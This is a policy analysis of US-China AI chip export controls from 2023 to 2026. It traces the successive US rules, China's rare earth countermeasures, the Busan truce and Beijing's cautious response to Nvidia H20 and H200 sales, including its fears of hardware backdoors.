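At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2023, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, repeated Biden's promises not to seek decoupling or halt China's economic development. Asked whether he believed the president, Xie did not say yes or no. He said only that he hoped the Americans would "translate these statements into concrete actions" (*Fireside Chat with Xie Feng*, 2023). He wanted the US to take Chinese companies and individuals off its sanctions lists, which by his count held more than 1,300 of them. He compared the chip controls to making a rival in a swimming race wear an outdated swimsuit.

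Later that year Da Wei, who leads Tsinghua's security centre, predicted in China-US Focus that the policy would survive but that it was "possible to shrink the yard and stabilize the fence". If he was right, Washington could reassure Beijing by removing some controls and promising not to add others.

### Whether the yard grew

Washington added controls instead. Three sets of rules between October 2023 and January 2025 provide the main test of Sullivan's promise.

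| Date | Main changes | Official American reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2023 | Covered AI chips that had fallen just below the 2022 limits; required licences for more than 40 additional countries and for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate | Redesigned chips could still train advanced AI, and Chinese buyers could obtain chips through other countries |
| December 2, 2024 | Added 140 organisations to the Entity List; restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and 24 types of chip-making equipment | Slow China's development of military AI and impair its domestic chip industry |
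| January 13, 2025 | The AI diffusion rule required licences for advanced AI chips almost worldwide, with easy access for 18 partners and caps for most other countries; it also controlled the internal numbers of the most advanced closed AI models | Keep chips and models from reaching China through third countries, and keep the most advanced AI in trusted hands |

The American case is strongest for the October 2023 controls. Under the October 2022 rules, an AI chip needed a licence if it was very powerful and could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia kept the power of its leading chip, slowed the connection and sold this version to China as the A800. Because the A800 could still train large models, the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023 and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area.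 That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day.

The October 2023 update closed a gap that any government serious about keeping AI training chips from China's military would have closed, whatever it thought about China's rise, so it should barely change Beijing's estimate of American motives. Most of the changes raised the fence by tightening controls on much the same technology as before, although the rule also covered more chips and many more places.

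The December 2024 rule is harder to defend as a way of closing gaps in earlier controls. Some of its additions did close gaps. A chip factory can obtain restricted tools through an unlisted partner, for example, so officials listed more of the companies around such factories. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also announced that it aimed to impair China's development of its own chip industry, on the grounds that the industry threatened the security of the United States and its allies. Yellen had said that US measures were not designed to stifle China's technological modernisation. A Chinese official who had read both statements would have found it difficult to see how impairing the chip industry differed from stifling modernisation.

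The diffusion rule contradicted a different part of Sullivan's description. In 2023 he had said that the controls concerned a small number of countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. Under the new rule, most of the world, including countries friendly to Washington, needed permission to buy large numbers of AI chips. Officials could reply that China remained the target and that smugglers and foreign data centres had made a wider rule necessary. The problem was real, but it also meant that the yard had no natural boundary, because chips could always travel through another country or company. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

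American critics reached similar conclusions. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that the yard was never small, since officials treated chips, AI, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security. He also disputes that the original controls covered only "advanced" technology, since they applied to factories making 16- or 14-nanometre processors when leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. Triolo works for a consultancy and has long opposed the controls. His point about factories undermines Sullivan's claim that the restrictions concerned only the most advanced chips, but it does not refute the military case for them, because weapons can use older chips.

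In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024), Geoffrey Gertz of the Washington think tank CNAS called the expansion of technology restrictions one of Biden's enduring legacies. He thought the policy had two incompatible aims, to transform technology competition with China and to leave the world economy undisturbed. But he wrote that Biden's officials had been reluctant to use their new tools broadly, and he expected Trump to use them at full force. Chinese critics rarely gave Biden credit for this restraint, perhaps because the tools would remain after he left office.

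### How far Beijing's thinking had moved

By mid-2024 Chinese strategists were arguing less about Washington's intentions than about its strength. In a study that July, Yu drew on official remarks, state media, scholars' publications and private conversations in China and the West, and found broad agreement that the main causes of the worsening relationship could not be reversed. Early hopes that Biden would be gentler than Trump had faded, and cautious optimism that China could bide its time had given way to an expectation of long and hostile competition.

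Yu sorts the strategists by their view of American power:

- **Those who think it will last.** These are mostly well-travelled scholars of international relations, including Yan, who expect any US decline to be slow and uneven. They want Beijing to be measured in its dealings with Washington.
- **Those who see steady decline but want coexistence.** Yu finds them mainly in government institutes. Chen Wenxin of CICIR describes a "strategic stalemate" that could make peaceful coexistence possible, or break down.
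- **Those who expect China to win.** Most are not specialists on the United States. They include Fudan's Zhang Weiwei, who has millions of followers online and lectured the party's Politburo in 2021.

Yu could not tell which group had the most influence and thinks that policy drew on all of them. Even the scholars who advised moderation did so because they thought the United States was strong and they feared the damage a fight would do, not because they trusted American officials' assurances.

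The former ambassador Cui Tiankai, whom Yu lists among the retired diplomats who advise the leadership, dismissed the "small yard" with a Chinese idiom about looking at the sky from the bottom of a well. Li Wei of Renmin University took the restrictions just as seriously but drew a lesson less welcome to the government, warning that China could not innovate in isolation or by state direction alone and would still need foreign talent and private investment.

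Yu's own evidence suggests that the change began while Trump was president, before Biden could have caused it. The speech she cites for Xi's phrase "protracted competition" dates from September 2020. That December, a *People's Daily* article by He Yiting, one of Xi's advisers on ideology, warned that China's surroundings were becoming more difficult.

She also argues that domestic politics and the economy matter more to China's US policy than anything Washington does. Chinese leaders sometimes calm relations to help the economy and sometimes blame the United States for economic troubles. Hass (2023) offers a similar outside interpretation in *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*. He saw no sign that Beijing expected better relations, and thought it was trying to reduce the pressure for a while so it could prepare for worse. If he is right, Chinese officials had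 good reason to attend talks with the Americans even if they believed none of the assurances.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, where Xi also gave assurances of his own. The meeting also produced a rare American concession. The Commerce Department took a Chinese police forensics institute off the Entity List, where it had been since 2020 over alleged abuses in Xinjiang, and China agreed to act against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The institute had little to do with chips, but the exchange showed that Washington would remove a restriction if it wanted something enough, which Chinese negotiators could remember in talks on AI.

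The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He concludes that the two governments came to discuss different things. He slightly overstates the contrast between the delegations, since American diplomats helped to lead theirs and China's included officials from economic and technology agencies. But the two governments' public accounts support his conclusion. Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI.

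To the American side, the Chinese demand looked like an attempt to trade cooperation on safety for chips. Singer calls this "chips for safety", says it was rejected in 2024, and thinks it should be rejected again. If an AI accident could hurt both countries, each has a reason to prevent it even if it gets nothing in return.

Chinese officials also had a serious argument, which was that the Americans were proposing to discuss the dangers of very advanced AI while trying to stop China from building it. They could reasonably wonder whether information about Chinese models would help Washington design the next control, or whether "safety" would become another reason to impose one. China's delegates may still have been interested in safety, but they had no way to separate it from the chip controls, their clearest evidence of what the United States wanted.

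On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on a range of Chinese goods, including 100% on electric cars and 50% on semiconductors. The tariffs were a response to Chinese subsidies and separate from export controls. But they weakened the claim that Washington restricted trade only inside a small yard, because few people would call an electric car a military technology. The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

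### Lima and the sixteen days after it

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts, which was not true of most of the assurances at Bali, so neither could later deny it. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, but China had not.

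It was the two leaders' first substantive joint statement about AI, and it was easy to make because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up any weapons, chips or controls. They included no way to verify the commitment and did not say how far AI could shape the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. The statement showed that the two countries could agree on AI where their interests matched, but it gave Beijing little reason to revise its view of American intentions.

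In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi complained that if the United States always said one thing and did another, it would damage its own image and the trust between the two countries. He had said much the same in Bali. This time he also used the American metaphor, saying that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences".

The Commerce Department issued its December controls sixteen days later. Rules of this length take months to write, and officials had also been negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment, so the American side in Lima must have known that the rule was coming. Chinese officials probably expected it too, because journalists had been reporting on the plans since the summer. The timing therefore need not mean that Biden deceived Xi. But neither the meeting nor the agreement on nuclear weapons had any visible effect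 on the controls, which is what Chinese officials would have predicted.

Beijing answered within a day, faster and more forcefully than it had in October 2022. MOFCOM accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. On December 3 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, fibre optics and ammunition. China had required licences for gallium and germanium exports since 2023, a rule it announced just before Yellen's visit. Four Chinese industry associations also warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable, and urged them to buy elsewhere.

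The ban cost China little in lost sales, but it showed that Chinese officials had studied the American rules closely. MOFCOM threatened to punish anyone, in any country, who passed the banned Chinese metals on to the United States, much as Washington had claimed the right to control chips that foreign factories made for Huawei.

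## The affiliates rule, rare earths and the Busan truce, 2025

In October 2025 China used the same method on a far more important group of materials, rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. It announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to export certain products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, in Busan, South Korea, Trump agreed to suspend a new US export control and Xi agreed to suspend the new Chinese ones. Chinese officials had spent years asking Washington to turn its assurances into actions, and they obtained this suspension by threatening to restrict exports.

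### From Geneva to Madrid

The dispute began in April 2025, when Trump put a 34% tariff on Chinese goods and the two governments raised tariffs on each other several times. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. After negotiators met in Geneva in May, the two governments removed most of the new tariffs, and China promised to suspend or cancel its other countermeasures.

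Each side soon had reason to think the other had broken the Geneva deal. The day after the joint statement, the US Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It softened the wording after China protested. American officials reportedly thought China was too slow to resume rare earth exports, and by the end of May they had restricted sales to China of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology. In London in June, China agreed to approve qualifying export licences and Washington agreed to lift a series of restrictions.

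Cui Fan, a professor of trade law in Beijing, set out this chronology in a blog post in October 2025. The post appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Cui cannot speak for the government, but he advises MOFCOM and was defending its measures.

Cui thinks the London talks were probably the first negotiation in which Washington responded to China's complaints about export controls, after years of insisting that national security was not negotiable. He exaggerates a little, since Trump had lifted the ZTE ban in 2018 and Biden had taken a police institute off the Entity List in 2023. But those were concessions to single organisations. After London, Chinese negotiators could treat the controls more generally as negotiable.

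The talks moved to Stockholm in July and ended in Madrid on September 15. Negotiators in Madrid reportedly reached a basic framework on investment, trade and TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. As Cui describes it, the framework did not bar either side from adding export controls.

### The 50% ownership test

On September 29 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed ones. Before then, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but covered a legally separate subsidiary only if officials had listed it too.

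Suppose a listed Chinese chipmaker owns 60% of a packaging company, which in turn owns half of a testing company. Neither subsidiary is on the list. Under the old rule, an American supplier could sell to both as it would to any other Chinese firm. Under the new rule, it needs a licence to sell to the packaging company, because a listed firm owns more than half of it, and to the testing company, because the packaging company is now restricted and owns half of it. The chipmaker's indirect share of the testing company is only 30%. If the chipmaker had held that 30% directly, the rule would not have applied automatically, although the supplier would have had to look into the connection before selling.

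Stakes held by different listed companies also add up. In one example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, and their combined 50% is enough to restrict it. A supplier that does not know who owns its customer must find out, apply for a licence or qualify for an exemption, and the bureau can penalise even an honest mistake.

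Because large companies own many subsidiaries, which own others, the rule multiplied the number of restricted firms without adding any names to the list. The data company WireScreen counted about 1,300 Chinese parties on the list and estimated that the rule added more than 20,000 subsidiaries. WireScreen sells ownership data and so benefits from a high estimate, but Cui also expected the total to rise from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

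The bureau expected only about 200 more licence applications a year from the changes to its two main lists. Both figures could be right, because many of the subsidiaries probably never buy controlled American goods, and a supplier that expects a refusal may stop selling instead of applying. According to Cui, some American companies suspended business because they could not tell whether the rule covered their partners.

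### Who broke what

Cui places the affiliates rule in a series of American measures around the Madrid talks. Two days before the talks opened, Washington put 23 Chinese companies on the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip sector. China responded the next day with investigations into American chip imports and into US discrimination against its chip industry. Cui says Washington listed 11 more Chinese organisations the day after the talks ended, and China restricted six American ones on September 25. Washington then issued the affiliates rule, which MOFCOM called "extremely malicious". After more listings on October 8, Cui counted about 20 new American restrictions since Madrid.

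He also blames the rule for the Dutch government's move on September 30 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The Dutch government said it acted because the company was badly run.

Cui says that experts disagree about whether the two sides had any understanding, formal or informal, that Washington would refrain from new controls during the talks, and that new measures harmed the relationship either way. His complaint is therefore about a pattern in which an American restriction follows soon after each agreement, as Chinese officials had seen after Geneva and after Biden's last meeting with Xi in Lima. But this pattern is weaker evidence of bad faith than a broken promise would be, and China was also adding restrictions that September.

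On October 9 MOFCOM issued seven notices. The most far-reaching would have required foreign companies, from December 1, to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also covered products made with Chinese rare earth technology, barred sales to foreign militaries, and provided for closer scrutiny of sales for advanced chip production. It had a 50% ownership test like the American one. Other notices added five more rare earths and some battery materials to China's control list.

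Washington gave a very different account. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that his officials were "closing the loopholes". Before the rule, a listed company could set up a new firm to buy what it could not buy itself, and officials then had to find and list that firm separately. The US Treasury had used the same 50% test in financial sanctions for years. The rule also applied to listed companies from every country, and Chinese organisations made up only about a third of the list. These facts make the American explanation credible, but they do not explain why officials issued the rule two weeks after Madrid, when they must have known that Chinese companies would be among those hit hardest.

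American officials said that China's response came "out of the blue". One told the *Financial Times* that Beijing had used the affiliates rule as an "excuse", arguing that nobody could have written such complex controls in two weeks. Cui agrees that China had prepared them. The party called for laws that would apply abroad in 2019, and the regulation behind the October notice took effect in December 2024. He is surprised that American officials did not expect the controls, since the United States has applied its own laws to foreign companies for decades.

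The affiliates rule also seems to have taken months to prepare. Its docket number begins with 250509, apparently for May 9, 2025, the day before the Geneva talks began. Governments often draft measures before they decide to use them, so early preparation by either side is weak evidence of whether that side meant to keep its agreements.

A more serious charge is that China's response was out of proportion. According to Cui, Rush Doshi, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Washington could match China's rule only by requiring a licence for every sale, anywhere, of any chip made with American technology. Cui replies that China had copied its tools from the United States and used them more sparingly. By his count, China controlled about 900 items and the United States more than 3,000. He also counted 74 American organisations on China's control list and more than 1,100 Chinese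 ones on the US Entity List.

These counts understate the severity of China's response. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so a single rule on them can do more damage than hundreds of listings. The rule also covered companies in countries outside the dispute. Cui is more persuasive when he points out that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that American civilian buyers could still apply. But Chinese officials did not have to refuse many applications for the threat to work. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

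### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30. Unlike at Bali, both governments published the central exchange of concessions. Tracking People's Daily's *US Factsheet Outlines China's Pledges as Part of Trump-Xi Deal* compares MOFCOM's account with the White House's. In both, the United States suspends the affiliates rule for a year, while China suspends its October 9 controls. Both also mention lower American tariffs and a pause in the two countries' measures against each other's shipping.

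The White House claimed more than that. It said China would buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028, end its investigations of American chip companies, and issue general licences for rare earths, which it called the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed in April. MOFCOM's summary did not mention general licences. More than a year later, according to Global Rift, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths under the April controls.

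Within days, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, told his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, that he hoped the United States would honour its commitment not to seek to contain China. So Chinese officials were still asking for the verbal assurance, even after getting something more concrete.

The suspensions lasted the full year. On September 23, 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue for another two months. He also said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both governments carried out the extension in November.

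| Measure | After Busan | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended for one year | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's controls of October 9, 2025 | Suspended for one year | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended for one year, except for military buyers | Suspended until January 27, 2027, with the same exception |
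| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Still in force | Still in force |

Neither government repealed its measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) only delays the affiliates rule, so it will take effect in January unless officials act again. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that China attached a warning to its own extension. Its tariff commission noted that Washington planned new tariffs to replace those American courts had struck down, and said China would adjust its countermeasures accordingly.

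### Whether leverage can replace trust

Chinese diplomats had protested against the Entity List for years without getting Washington to suspend a general rule. After the rare earth controls, they got a suspension in three weeks. The obvious lesson is that American restraint came from Chinese leverage rather than an American promise. Cui, writing before Busan, implies this when he describes Chinese countermeasures as intended to "deter further harm" and bring both sides back to cooperation. In public, Chinese experts often prefer a kinder explanation. When China extended its suspension of the gallium ban, Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, called it a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

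The clearest argument that China's export controls are meant as leverage comes from outside the Chinese government. In *Understanding China's Export Controls*, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) conclude that China built the system mainly to deter, coerce and retaliate. It was meant to make other governments "think twice" about sanctions, or at least face greater consequences for imposing them. Because the system closely copies American rules, the researchers infer that Beijing wants to escalate in a balanced way, using rare earths as it believes Washington uses chips.

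They find a secondary industrial purpose in the export controls. If China exports fewer raw materials, its companies can sell more of the batteries and electric cars made from them, at a higher profit. This complicates the truce for Washington, because Beijing might want to keep a control that helps its industry even if the United States behaved well. American officials face the same problem as Chinese officials reading a US chip rule: it could be meant for security or for commercial advantage.

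Leverage probably brought about the suspension, but it was not the only influence. Trump also wanted soybean sales and action on fentanyl, and he had spared ZTE in 2018 without a rare earth threat. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested after a summit in May 2026 that both leaders were bargaining from weakness, Trump because of his unpopularity and Xi because of a poor economy. A leader in that position might keep a truce because he could not withstand a trade war, whatever the other side threatens.

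China's leverage also had limits. The Busan truce left the main chip controls and the Entity List itself in place, and Washington's later approval of some Nvidia chip sales was a separate decision. Washington had leverage too. China agreed in London to approve rare earth licences after Washington had cut off chip-design software, so an American official could equally conclude that Chinese restraint depends on American pressure.

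In the truce, each government assures the other that it will hold back its controls if the other does the same. But the truce is very weak evidence that these assurances are sincere, because neither side would gain by breaking them while both threats are in place. Suppose Beijing again starts with a 20% estimate that Washington is restrained. It thinks that under the rare earth threat, a restrained government would suspend the rule 95% of the time, and one seeking to contain China would do so 85% of the time. The suspension then raises Beijing's estimate only to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any threat strong enough to make both kinds of government likely to suspend the rule.

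Beijing would learn more about US intentions if its leverage faded. If American companies could get enough rare earths elsewhere, a restrained US government might still leave the affiliates rule suspended, while one that wanted to contain China would probably bring it back. But Chinese leaders who expect the rule to return have a reason to use their leverage while they still have it, or to demand concessions that Washington cannot easily reverse. Washington has a similar problem with chips. One chapter of the study describes Huawei helping to build a Chinese chip industry that sanctions cannot stop, and as that industry improves, the threat of cutting China off weakens.

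Countries also lose leverage faster when they use it. The ZTE ban pushed China to replace American parts, and Qiao-Franco and colleagues now advise European governments to find other sources of critical minerals. A truce of this kind can still last for years if substitutes are slow to arrive. It gives both countries time to negotiate but no reason to stop looking for substitutes.

Cui proposed a more durable arrangement in which both sides would agree to a standstill, with no new barriers before or during talks, then reduce existing barriers step by step, and finally promise not to undo what they had agreed. Busan temporarily reduced barriers, but neither government's account of it includes a general ban on new ones. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technologies. On November 16, a week after both governments extended the truce, Washington issued the remote-access rule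 on chips in data centres abroad.

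## How Beijing read the reopening of Nvidia chip sales, 2025 and 2026

During the trade fights of 2025, Washington twice let Nvidia sell China AI chips that it had previously blocked. It allowed the H20 again in July, three months after stopping it, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of whether looser controls make Chinese officials less suspicious, and the result was discouraging for Washington. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden flaws in the H20, and in November 2026 they were still blocking entry to the mainland for most of the H200s that Chinese companies wanted.

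### The H20 and the fear of a backdoor

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the US limits on chips for China. The Trump administration blocked it anyway in April 2025 because it worried that the Chinese military would use the chip to develop AI. After the administration reversed that decision in July, Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to Fortune (2025). The company also agreed to give the US government 15% of the proceeds.

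American officials presented the decision as a way to stay ahead of China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on July 15 that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted to keep "one step ahead of what they can build" and to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". In Quartz's fuller version of the interview, he added that the Chinese "still rely upon" that technology. Bessent and Lutnick also said that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth in the Chinese market, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

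Lutnick's word "addicted" was a bad choice because it recalls the opium trade, over which Britain went to war with China in 1839. Chinese schools teach that war as the start of a century of humiliation, and Tom's Hardware noted the word's cultural undertones. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarises a *Financial Times* report that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that regulators then pushed companies harder to use Chinese chips. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources, so its report is better evidence of what regulators did than of how offended the leaders were.

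On July 21 the Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden features that let a manufacturer collect data or control a device remotely. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the official reasons, which were that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips and that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not claim to have found a backdoor in an H20, and Nvidia said there were none.

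The tracking proposals were real, however. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have required location checks on controlled chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring them. The checks were meant to catch smugglers taking banned chips to China. A chip that reports its location cannot necessarily be switched off from abroad, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else it might do. An American plan to enforce the ban on the best chips therefore gave Chinese regulators a reason to distrust the chips Washington was willing to sell.

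A summons carries no penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal review. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a review that took less than two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that official notices discouraged firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. According to the *Financial Times*, the cyberspace regulator told large technology firms to stop new H20 orders until it finished a security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, went further and asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

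These instructions suggest two motives. Fear of spying would explain why officials worried most about government work, but it explains less well why an economic planning agency would discourage a private company from buying any Nvidia chip for any purpose.

State media repeated the warning, but foreign reports sometimes exaggerated its authority. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* describes a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" on a *People's Daily* social media account. ThePrint called it a *People's Daily* editorial, which would carry much more authority. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, disputes that the newspaper published such a commentary. The claim that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor came from Yuyuan Tantian, another state-linked social media account, according to The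 Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), whose statements carry official authority, denied that Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip at China's request. The two governments were in the middle of trade talks, and the denial may have been meant to show that China owed nothing in return.

Some outsiders thought the whole campaign was a bargaining tactic. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among China specialists that September, suggested that Beijing was pressing Nvidia to gain leverage over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. Washington offered a better chip three months later, but Huang had his own reasons to lobby for that, so the offer does not prove that Beijing had planned it.

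### The H200 and its conditions

The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation in late 2024. Washington still bars Blackwell data-centre chips from China. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited reports that the White House had approved the older chip because officials concluded that a Huawei system of linked chips performed as well as a similar Nvidia system using Blackwell. If Huawei's system was that capable, blocking the H200 would do less to hold China back and would leave more customers to Huawei.

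In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* lists the main terms:

- **Payment.** The US government receives 25% of the revenue.
- **Testing.** The chips pass through the United States, and an independent laboratory with its headquarters there verifies each shipment.
- **Volume.** Sales to China cannot exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the chip in the United States.
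- **Use.** Chinese buyers must certify that they will not put the chips to military use.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipping it through the United States is a long detour. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the payment as a 25% tariff on chips entering the United States before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why Washington collects the money when the chips enter the country. The detour has an innocent explanation, but it also gives Americans physical access to chips they know are going to China.

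By the time Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had arrived by late May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributed the delay to Communist Party restrictions on purchases. Trump similarly said on his way home that China had not approved the chips "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own.

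### The explanation from Fudan University

CGAIG, the AI governance centre at Fudan University, gave a fuller Chinese explanation in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published on May 25, before any of the chips had reached the mainland. The centre accepted that China was being cautious, but said American officials were "mistaking effect for cause" when they blamed unwilling buyers, because the licence terms had helped to make China unwilling.

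The analysts distinguish "conditional approval" from fair market access. In an ordinary market, Alibaba and Nvidia would agree on a price and quantity, and Alibaba could expect to buy again next year. Under the H200 terms, American officials decide who may buy chips, how many they may buy and how they may use them, and can refuse the next application. The analysts think that if Beijing accepted the revenue share and the testing, it could seem to be letting Washington profit from China's computing infrastructure and recognising American authority over supply-chain rules.

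An American official could answer that China claims the same authority over rare earths, including the right to refuse to supply foreign militaries. Any government worried about weapons would also obviously ban military use. The 25% payment is much harder to defend on security grounds, because it doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. To a Chinese reader, it suggests that Washington will accept the risk in exchange for money.

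The analysts say the testing terms increased Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors. American officials presumably want to confirm that the chips are the model on the licence, but someone who can open a shipment to inspect it can also alter it. The added risk is limited, because Nvidia designs the chip and could in principle build in a backdoor before production. Testing the chips in the United States mainly adds a chance to alter particular units for a known buyer. Chinese engineers testing samples would be less likely to detect a change to a few chips than one made to all of them, and the reported terms give China no role in the inspection.

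The analysts also argue that Chinese chips have made it easier for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's. Domestic products accounted for more than 41% of AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) shipped in the Chinese market in 2025, and developers had adapted models such as DeepSeek-V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing therefore gives up less by refusing than it would if it had no domestic supplier and had to either accept poor terms or leave its companies without computing power. It also has more to lose if large imports of H200s take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

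The 41% figure counts units shipped, not their computing power, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese alternatives still could not match the H200. US controls and Chinese purchasing advice had also kept Nvidia's chips out of the market, which raised the domestic share without making Chinese chips any better. The figure shows that China had a growing industry to protect, but not that its companies could manage comfortably without American chips.

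The analysts had good reason to call the supply unstable, since the H20 had gone from legal to blocked and back within four months. They also quote Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's leading technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips and software has to rewrite much of its code if the supply stops, so an interrupted supply could hurt it more than never having had one.

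### Companies wanted the chips

On November 20, 2026, Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" while they tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account doesn't distinguish Chinese companies, which badly wanted Nvidia chips, from their government, which limited what they could have.

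In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials wanted the companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that month that Washington was licensing more buyers, although deliveries remained negligible.

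The first known batches reached the mainland in the summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. By then Washington had reportedly cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, for example in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

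By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia's accounts make that number look high. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25. A server with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or roughly $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 65,000 chips. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or much of it came from sales outside that quarter's figure. Even sales of 65,000 chips would suggest that Chinese buyers were interested.

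Prices and orders also show strong demand. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for the same server, according to one of Reuters' sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, which US rules allow in China. The orders had a list price above $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Companies that expect rationing often order more than they need, so true demand, though clearly not weak, was probably smaller than the orders.

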